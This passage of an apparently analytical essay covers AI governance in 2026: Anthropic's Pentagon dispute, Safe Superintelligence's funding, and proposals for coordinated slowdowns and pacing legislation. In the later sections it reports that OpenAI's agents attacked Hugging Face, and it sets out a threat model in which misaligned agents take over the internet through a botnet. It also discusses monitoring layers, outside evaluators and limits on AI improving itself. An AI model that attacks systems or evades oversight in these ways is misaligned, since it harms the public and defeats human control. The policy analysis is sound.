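That is a serious point, and AI safety researchers would agree that testing can miss hidden behaviour. But it applies to every company's models, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box". The difference was that the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, contractors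 cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Lin's ruling lets them use it in other work and lets other agencies use it.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

The $200 million Pentagon agreement was small for Anthropic, which by the third quarter of 2026 took in that much in little more than a day. The greater danger was that other customers would leave. More than a hundred companies contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

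Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence-related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. It was assuming that it would lose all business with federal agencies and defence contractors. Lin's order of 26 March prevented this within a month. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the formal designation alone left the vast majority of customers unaffected.

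In September, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic said it had already lost billions. The evidence in the California ruling supports the forecast better than it supports that claim. Investors took the danger seriously enough for Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) to put "Trump risk" in the headline of their report on Anthropic's stock market filing, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, but the listing still went ahead.

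Some consumers rewarded Anthropic. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's announcement.

Anthropic also had many allies in court. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists fifteen outside briefs for Anthropic in the main round of filings in April, and only one, Thayer's, for the government. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups and four technology trade associations. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity, but neither company filed its own.

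### What rivals did

Hegseth had told Amodei, correctly, that the Pentagon had many other vendors. Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to allow all lawful uses of its models on classified systems, and OpenAI announced its own deal for classified systems within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Google accepted similar terms in April.

OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the contract allowed the models to be used for all lawful purposes and relied largely on existing law and technical safeguards to enforce those limits. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater". Altman conceded that the hurried deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance.

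Anthropic made its refusal alone, so the Pentagon lost one supplier but not the technology. Race models predict this weakness in unilateral commitments. If OpenAI and Google had insisted on the same contractual limits, Hegseth would have had to compromise, accept a weaker model or try to compel one of the three companies. The brief from OpenAI and Google employees suggests that some staff would have supported insisting on those limits.

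### The contest for political backing

The Pentagon dispute came during a wider fight over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fundraising group that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It raised $125 million by the end of the year. In February 2026, two weeks before Hegseth's deadline, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei claimed in the leaked memo that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it supported regulation and had not supported Trump.

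Anthropic's critics see its support for regulation as self-interested. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company shapes regulation to its own advantage. If a safety law cost each developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 20 percent.

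Amodei replied that Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of start-ups and would gain nothing by harming them. He added that California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main requirements. This is a good answer for small companies, but it does not cover large rivals, which may have to spend more than Anthropic to meet standards it already follows. Still, a law can help one company and also protect the public, so Anthropic's motives do not determine whether a particular rule is worth having.

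### Holding to a principle against the government

Anthropic kept its two limits and survived, partly because it had advantages that few companies share. Most of its revenue came from private customers, and it could afford to fight in two courts at once. The government also still wanted its technology. In April, while defending the blacklist, officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency began using the model. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might have had to give in before a court could intervene.

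The courts stopped the government from cutting Anthropic off from the whole federal market and federal contractors, but they have so far let the Pentagon treat an openly stated safety limit as a security risk. If that ruling stands, the next company to refuse the Pentagon could lose its military customers under the 2018 act, so its directors may prefer to give way.

The case is weaker evidence of how Anthropic would behave if safety required it to stop developing a model. Anthropic lost some customers by refusing two uses, but the refusal did not slow its research. On 24 February, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, Anthropic's new safety policy took effect without the old promise to stop development in such a case. There is no evidence that the Pentagon influenced that change. But if Anthropic had kept the old promise, it could have lost its place among the leading AI companies, a much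 greater loss than it suffered by defying the Pentagon.

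## Safe Superintelligence and other ways to pay for research without products

Anthropic could defy the Pentagon partly because most of its revenue came from private customers. But customers also put a company under pressure to meet launch dates. A safety-first project might avoid that pressure by selling nothing, if it could find someone else to pay for its computers.

### OpenAI's years as a charity

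Before Safe Superintelligence, OpenAI tried to pay for research without products. When it started in December 2015, it announced that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other backers had committed $1 billion. Altman and Greg Brockman had planned to raise only $100 million. Musk told them by email to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless", and said he would cover whatever others did not provide. OpenAI published the email in 2024 during its dispute with him. By its account, the nonprofit received a little over $130 million in donations, including less than $45 million from Musk.

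That was enough to run a good laboratory at first. In 2017 OpenAI spent about $7.9 million on cloud computing. But early that year its leaders tried to estimate how much computing power AGI would need, and concluded that they would have to raise billions of dollars a year. At $2 billion a year, all the donations OpenAI ever received would have lasted 24 days, and the full $1 billion would have lasted six months.

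Depending on donors also gave the largest donor a great deal of power. When the founders discussed creating a for-profit company in 2017, Musk wanted majority ownership, control of the board and to be chief executive, according to OpenAI. It says that he withheld funding during the talks and that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, paid for salaries and operations. Musk left the board in February 2018. A year later OpenAI turned to investors, offering them capped profits.

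### A company with one product

Ilya Sutskever was part of those discussions as OpenAI's chief scientist. In June 2024, a month after he left, he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with his OpenAI colleague Daniel Levy and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple, as Hetzner (2024) reported. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person. In its founding statement, Safe Superintelligence promised "one goal and one product" and a business model that would insulate safety and progress from "short-term commercial pressures". Sutskever said he meant "safe like nuclear safety", not the moderation of online content, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*

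The statement is less cautious about speed. SSI plans to "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, but does not explain how to measure whether safety is ahead.

Investors paid a lot for this plan. SSI raised $1 billion in 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Nolan's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup* (2025). It then raised $2 billion more in a round led by the investment firm Greenoaks. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* (2025) put the new valuation at $32 billion, though SSI still had nothing to sell. Alphabet, which owns SSI's competitor Google DeepMind, also invested, and its cloud business agreed to supply SSI with Google's own AI chips.

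On 27 July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced another investment in SSI. The companies did not disclose the amount, but a person briefed on the deal told Seetharaman that it was $5 billion. The deal gives SSI access to Nvidia's newest computing platform, Vera Rubin, and SSI expects to have ten times as much computing power within a year. "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling," SSI wrote in a post (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). OpenAI's founders had reached a similar point in 2017, when good ideas were no longer enough and they needed much larger computers.

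Nvidia's reasons for investing may have little to do with whether SSI succeeds. Semafor argues that Nvidia is in effect paying for a customer, because much of its reported $5 billion investment will come back as chip purchases. If SSI fails, somebody else will want its computer. Such deals have raised worries about "circular" financing, in which a supplier lends or gives its customers the money to buy its products. Nvidia was also considering a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026).

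An investor like Nvidia can wait for products because it earns money when SSI buys chips. It would have less reason to wait if SSI decided to stop scaling up for safety reasons.

### How long the money would last

The three sums come to $8 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia’s Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites the data company PitchBook's total of more than $7 billion. The table below uses $8 billion and does not subtract SSI's spending to date, which SSI has not published.

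The first row assumes each of 50 employees costs $2 million a year. The second assumes SSI used to spend $300 million a year on computing and now spends ten times that. The third uses the research group Epoch AI's estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing for research in 2024. The last two use the $70.7 billion that Anthropic has contracted to pay, mostly for computing, in the year after September 2026.

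| Yearly spending | What it would cover | How long $8 billion would last |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Staff only | 80 years |
| $3 billion | Ten times SSI's assumed earlier computing | 2 years and 8 months |
| $5 billion | OpenAI's research computing in 2024 | 19 months |
| $17.7 billion | A quarter of Anthropic's payments | 5 months |
| $70.7 billion | All of Anthropic's payments | 6 weeks |

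The last row is too harsh on SSI. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever argued that his rivals devote much of their computing power to serving customers and much of their research effort to product features. SSI can put all of its computing power and effort into research. He also pointed out that the Transformer design needed no more than 64 of the chips available in 2017. If SSI has found a more efficient method, it may not need to match its rivals' budgets.

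Even so, SSI probably has enough money for a few years of serious research but not for a long contest at the frontier. With no revenue, it would also find delays expensive. At $3 billion a year in spending, a six-month safety delay would use up $1.5 billion, unless SSI could cut its computing bill during the delay. Anthropic and Google would keep earning money from their older models. After a long delay, SSI might therefore need another round of investment when its main asset was a dangerous system.

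### Who could stop SSI?

At its founding, SSI did not disclose its legal structure or how its investors would make their money back. More than two years later, its chief executive is Sutskever, who once helped to dismiss a chief executive he thought dishonest. He leads the company with Levy. SSI is not publicly known to have a nonprofit parent, an independent trust or a safety committee that could overrule them, and outsiders cannot tell who, if anyone, could dismiss Sutskever.

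Some legal checks also depend on sales. SSI is exempt from most of California's SB 53, including the duty to publish a safety framework, because it has no revenue. The European Union's rules for the most powerful models apply mainly once a company puts a model on the market. A laboratory could therefore build a very dangerous system for internal use and face fewer legal duties than a company selling a weaker one.

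Outside inspection could fill part of this gap. Nvidia (2026) invested after getting "rare access" to SSI's "closely guarded research". SSI is not publicly known to have given similar access to METR or any other independent safety evaluator. Secrecy fits the 2017 list's requirement of research closure, but it means the public has to rely on the founders, and on an investor that sells them chips, for assurance that the work is going well.

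Sutskever has partly changed his mind about building superintelligence in private. In the interview with Patel, he said he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually and in advance. He doubted that people could properly imagine very powerful AI without seeing it, and thought companies and governments would take safety more seriously once they had seen it. He said that even if SSI went straight for superintelligence, it would release the result in stages. He also said that superintelligence might take a long time, which was a practical reason to change the plan.

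Customers find faults that the developers missed, and it is safer to find them in a weak system. This is a strong argument against avoiding products altogether. But once SSI starts to sell weaker systems, it will face pressure from customers, competitors' prices and launch dates, much as OpenAI did.

It may already be close to that point. In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, said the company would launch its first language model within days, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). Sutskever said nothing about a launch. The article also reported speculation that the model could keep learning after training by updating itself as it read. If so, testing before release would be less informative, because the model's behavior might change after SSI had tested it.

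### Projects with many owners

SSI still has to satisfy private investors. Several proposals would instead spread ownership of AGI across countries, either through the stock market or through a project that governments run together.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, favours funding AGI through the stock market in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). Private companies would continue to build AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world would finance them by buying shares. Directors would run the companies under stronger corporate rules, and the government of the host country, most likely the United States, would regulate them. That government would also have to convince foreign shareholders that it would not seize their stakes.

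Bostrom's main argument is that the model could start soon because shares and company law already exist, whereas a new international body might take longer to negotiate than AGI takes to build. Shared ownership could also make rivals less hostile, because a country that owns part of the leading company benefits if that company wins. In the 2013 model, lower enmity reduces risk.

One weakness is that the benefits go to whoever can afford shares. Suppose a leading AI company is worth $1.5 trillion. Norway's oil fund, which holds about $2 trillion, could buy 1.3 percent of the company with a hundredth of its money. If a poor country with an annual output of $20 billion spent a hundredth of that output, it would get 0.013 percent. Bostrom accepts that the model is very imperfect. Richer countries or donors could buy shares on behalf of poorer countries.

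The strongest objection for a safety-first project, though, is that millions of new owners would still want a return. Wide ownership would share the profits among more people, but a delay would be just as expensive. Anthropic has already tried part of this model by listing on the stock market. Foreigners can buy its shares, but the founders hold most of the general vote, so wide ownership has given the world very little control.

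A project owned by governments could accept losses for longer. The best-known model is CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose members fund research and publish the results. But CERN's yearly budget is around $1.5 billion, less than a fortieth of what Anthropic has to pay in the coming year, and publishing AGI research openly would be dangerous. The research group Forethought prefers Intelsat as a precedent (*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, 2025).

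The United States and ten other countries set up Intelsat in 1964 to build a worldwide system of communications satellites. Members paid and voted roughly in proportion to their use. An American company, Comsat, managed the system and began with a 61 percent share. Washington had a reason to join because it kept control while its allies shared the cost. The allies got a say in the system and satellites they could not have built alone. Members later agreed to consult Intelsat before using a separate international system, to avoid doing Intelsat significant economic harm.

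Member governments would own an AGI project on these lines, and the United States would have the largest vote. If the project spent as much as Anthropic's $70.7 billion, a 61 percent share would cost the United States about $43 billion a year, somewhat less than twice NASA's budget. A government that thinks AGI is important could afford that. The members could also agree not to build rival systems. This would do more for safety than the public money, because the project could then take its time without a member overtaking it.

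But that works only for countries that join. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped create a competitor, Intersputnik, in 1971. An American-led AGI project without China would still have to race China, and might do so with more money and less outside criticism than today's companies. If China joined, the two governments would have to agree on who could command the project, and a government that lost a vote might be able to leave and continue alone.

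The project would also need engineers who now work for private companies, and the chips and models those companies own. Governments could buy these resources, hire the companies as contractors or take control by law, but each option would provoke opposition. Intelsat began under temporary agreements in 1964, and its permanent ones did not take effect until 1973. If Christiano is right about how soon AI could automate its own research, a project that took nine years to agree on its permanent rules could arrive too late.

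### The pressures that remain without customers

A company without customers does escape some pressures. SSI has not promised any buyer a model by a certain date, and it has no customers to lose to Google if it is late. It can abandon a dangerous system without breaking a sales contract. When OpenAI staff complained about poor monitoring, executives cited launch dates, a reason for refusing that managers at SSI could not give.

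SSI's investors could push it towards a product. Globes wrote that some of them were thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress on one. The report is unconfirmed, but a valuation of $32 billion makes sense only if SSI eventually earns a great deal. For shareholders who invested at that valuation to triple their money, SSI would have to be worth $96 billion, which at 20 times yearly profit means earning $4.8 billion a year. Sutskever has said that SSI is concentrating on research and that the way to make money will become clear later. His investors can tolerate that while they believe in the research, and he may be able to choose new ones if they lose patience. Investors would have the most influence when SSI was running out of money.

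Rivals can also hire away a company's staff, whether or not it sells anything. In 2025 Meta tried to buy SSI, and Sutskever turned it down. Ashcroft's *Ilya Sutskever snubbed Meta takeover and takes helm at Safe Superintelligence* reported that Gross, then chief executive, left for Meta anyway. Sutskever told Patel that nobody else at SSI had followed. That suggests the staff believe in the mission, but with just over 50 employees, SSI could lose much of its knowledge if even five senior researchers left. Shares in a company with no revenue are also hard to sell, while Meta can pay in cash and publicly traded stock.

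The race to build superintelligence would also continue. SSI loses no sales when a rival releases a better chatbot, but superintelligence is its only planned product, so it could lose its whole purpose if a rival builds it first. A lead over rivals therefore matters as much to SSI as to any other company.

SSI's silence may even make the race harder to slow. Fudenberg and Koh warn that long secrecy can stop rivals from keeping to a shared pace. A laboratory that releases no models gives its rivals little evidence of its progress, so they might assume that it is close behind them or ahead. To take part in a joint slowdown, SSI would have to let outsiders inspect its work.

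## The 2026 calls for all companies to slow down together

AI companies, whether or not they have customers, fear that a rival will pass them if they stop. If they all slow down by the same amount, each keeps its place and gets more time for safety work. An executive who refuses to stop alone can therefore sincerely favour all companies stopping together, and in September 2026 the leaders of several rival companies said they favoured this.

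For an agreement to work, the companies would have to settle in advance what triggers the slowdown, such as a model that can do most AI research by itself. Otherwise, each could decide that its own model had not reached that point. They would also need to verify that no company was secretly continuing development, and a company would have to lose more than it gained by breaking the agreement. The agreement would also have to be legal, which is far from certain when competitors plan together to hold back their products.

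### The July letter and the September call

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of its internal code and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

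Employees took up the idea on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Dario Amodei was one of them. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

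OpenAI supported the letter in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company expected that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it, but did not say how to recognise that point. Mowshowitz argues that companies and governments need to prepare early, because in an emergency they would either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

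By September, Amodei thought it was time for all AI companies to slow down together, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a large group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

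Amodei saw little point in the slowdowns proposed in 2023 because he did not know what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of that period could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models far more informative and thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

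He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access, which it would do regardless of what its rivals did.

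*Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* reported that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had all publicly agreed that AI needed a slower pace (Isaac, 2026). According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest laboratories took nine hours to agree (Berkowitz, 2026). *Pacing the frontier* quotes Altman's reply, which made one specific promise, to give independent evaluators the same access at OpenAI (Reece, 2026).

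### Two voluntary agreements

President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. But on 29 September he brought technology executives to the White House to sign a safety pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

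*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives all the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

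A company that followed all this would be safer, and might have caught the warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June. But the four layers do not limit how fast companies may develop AI. The auditor reports to the company's directors, so rivals would not learn whether the company was keeping its word. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies should police themselves. The accord creates no legal duties, though it allows that laws might follow. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

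On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The alerts could be useful, because in July other companies' executives had to press OpenAI for details of the Hugging Face attack. But the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

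The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google's absence matters most for a slowdown among companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic could both lose their lead to Google if they held back under such an agreement and Google did not.

### Competition law

Amodei wrote in September that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to slow down could have the same effects that a cartel seeks. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to each release one major model a year instead of two, their customers would have fewer models to choose from, and the three companies would save billions of dollars on training.

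A safety motive might not protect companies from antitrust liability if they agree to slow down together. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that defendants in antitrust cases cannot justify a restriction on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

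Competitors run less antitrust risk when they share warnings or agree on common tests, because each remains free to decide when to release a product. An agreement to slow down would probably need an exemption from Congress or a law that imposes the same limit on every company. Companies that obey such a law are not conspiring with one another, and the government can punish any that break it. A voluntary accord provides neither protection, even if the president signs it.

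### The November plan

On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation along these lines. He listed five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

The first is risk assessment. A company would have to assess the dangers each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose any serious incident the model caused. An assessment required only before release would not have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

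Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would also have to test frontier models for dangers in biology, hacking and loss of control, and for other threats to national security. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block its release, internal use or training. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure for these decisions, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". His company, Anthropic, has spent most of the year in court over a Pentagon decision that one judge found to be illegal retaliation.

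In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the power to block. He doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgments, because the science of risk assessment is too weak, but he still wants the government, rather than the companies, to decide.

Third, every frontier company would have to admit evaluators, with roughly the access employees have, who could check whether the company's safeguards work as it describes. Amodei calls this step the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. That was a fair criticism of the September proposal, under which companies would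 invite the evaluators themselves. The power to block training would partly answer it.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Amodei points out that companies have done this for years in harmless ways, such as having models write code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which builds the next, with no human understanding the process. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days to separate the two, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

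Finally, the law would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry. This part of the plan most needs a shared trigger. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can agree on whether safety has kept up, though a company that found more efficient methods could still speed up under a cap.

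Congress would have to pass all this. Democrats take control of both houses in January and have promised to act on AI. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, but Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans have "seen the consequences of their inaction" and may cooperate.

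### What the wait would do to a three-month lead

Suppose a company finishes a new model 90 days before its nearest rival has an equally good one. The new model would let the company's researchers work twice as fast as they do with the old one. The company can sell the new model at once, but its researchers must keep using the old one for 90 days. In that time they do work that would have taken 45 days with the new model, so the wait sets the company back 45 days.

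If the new model makes research k times as fast, a company that waits W days loses W(1 − 1/k) days, provided that developing the next model takes longer than the wait. The table assumes k is 2 and only the leader waits.

| Length of wait | Time lost per new model | Lead after one model | Models until the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7 days | 83 days | 13 |
| 60 days | 30 days | 60 days | 3 |
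| 90 days | 45 days | 45 days | 2 |

If the law makes the rival wait too, both companies lose the same amount of time and the leader stays 90 days ahead. A company that could not risk waiting alone can therefore accept a rule that makes every company wait.

A company that waits alone also loses more time as AI takes over more of the research. If the new model made research ten times as fast, a 90-day wait for that one model would set the leader back 81 days, nearly its whole lead. The temptation to cheat would grow at the same rate, and cheating would be hard to spot from outside because staff would be using the model for ordinary work in the same offices. An evaluator with access to internal records would be much more likely to notice.

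### What Anthropic will do alone

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October stock market filing as committing the company to only one part of the pacing plan on its own, the evaluators. He thinks the filing played down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, which a company trying to attract shareholders has an obvious reason to do.

A month later, Anthropic went slightly further. Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days after training each model before letting it do research on improving future ones. Anthropic also put off training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

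Lifland's group estimated that full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the coming acceleration. The group estimated that the postponed training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers carry on with other work in the meantime, though Lifland suspects the true figure is a little higher. These are median estimates from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the steps Anthropic has chosen so far hardly threaten its position.

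### Who would benefit

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture". The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) likewise asks who stands to gain most from the rules, and Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Karpf had made a related complaint in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), although he wants regulation. He objects to terms set by the company that was then winning the race and preparing to sell its shares.

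The critics have a point about the waiting period, since a rule that delays every company by the same number of days preserves the existing ranking. A challenger that hoped to overtake Anthropic by automating its research more boldly would lose that chance. The effect depends largely on how the law defines a model with "significantly greater capabilities". If it compares each model with the same company's last one, everyone waits and the leader stays ahead. A comparison with the best model in the industry would make only the leader wait, letting the others catch up.

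Other parts of the plan don't fit the accusation well. Amodei wants the federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and says companies that comply with it should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company trying to use regulation to protect itself would more likely ask Congress to override the states and limit lawsuits. Amodei also accepts Karpf's central argument, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" because a single defector could endanger the public.

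### China, and whether the plan is strong enough

An American law would not bind Chinese companies, so Amodei would slow them by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off Chinese customers' remote access to data centres, protecting American models from theft, and cracking down on distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Mowshowitz agrees that the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions.

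How long the American lead would last depends on the length of the wait. If a Chinese developer were six months behind and exempt, a 90-day wait that set American companies back 45 days per model would use up the lead after four models. Export controls could make the lead last longer by slowing the Chinese developer, but they might also make Beijing less willing to negotiate. Amodei wants both export controls and negotiations, and has welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

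Lifland thinks the plan is far too weak. His group estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. That estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If small improvements were exempt, a company could avoid the wait by introducing a series of upgrades, each too small to trigger it.

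He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that this would require an international deal because any American lead over China would be far shorter. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

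Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The two men disagree mostly about how hard alignment is. Amodei's plan might provide enough time, when combined with other limits, if another year or two of work would nearly solve alignment, but it would only postpone the danger if the problem needs decades.

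### Leaders who call for a slowdown and keep racing

On the day Brockman signed the White House accord, OpenAI launched a series of products meant to make AI more independent, including a personal assistant. Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Karpf noted that Amodei, though "very concerned" about the race, was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's listing, which went ahead in November.

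This doesn't prove that they are insincere. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that is willing to slow down with its rival still does slightly better by racing if it expects the rival to race. But an executive who only wanted good publicity would behave the same way, so what executives do on issues where they have less to lose is better evidence of their sincerity. Anthropic and Brockman have funded opposite sides of the fight over AI regulation, and Amodei has asked for a law that would let the government block Anthropic's own training runs.

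Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic's "race to the top" more sharply. Amodei now concedes that leading speeds up the whole field, and that a company can, to some extent, pull its rivals towards safer practices without being first. If so, Anthropic could give up part of its lead and keep much of its influence. Amodei says Anthropic has done this many times and lost a substantial amount of revenue or lead as a result. With a model that doubles the pace of research, its new 14-day wait would set it back by one week.
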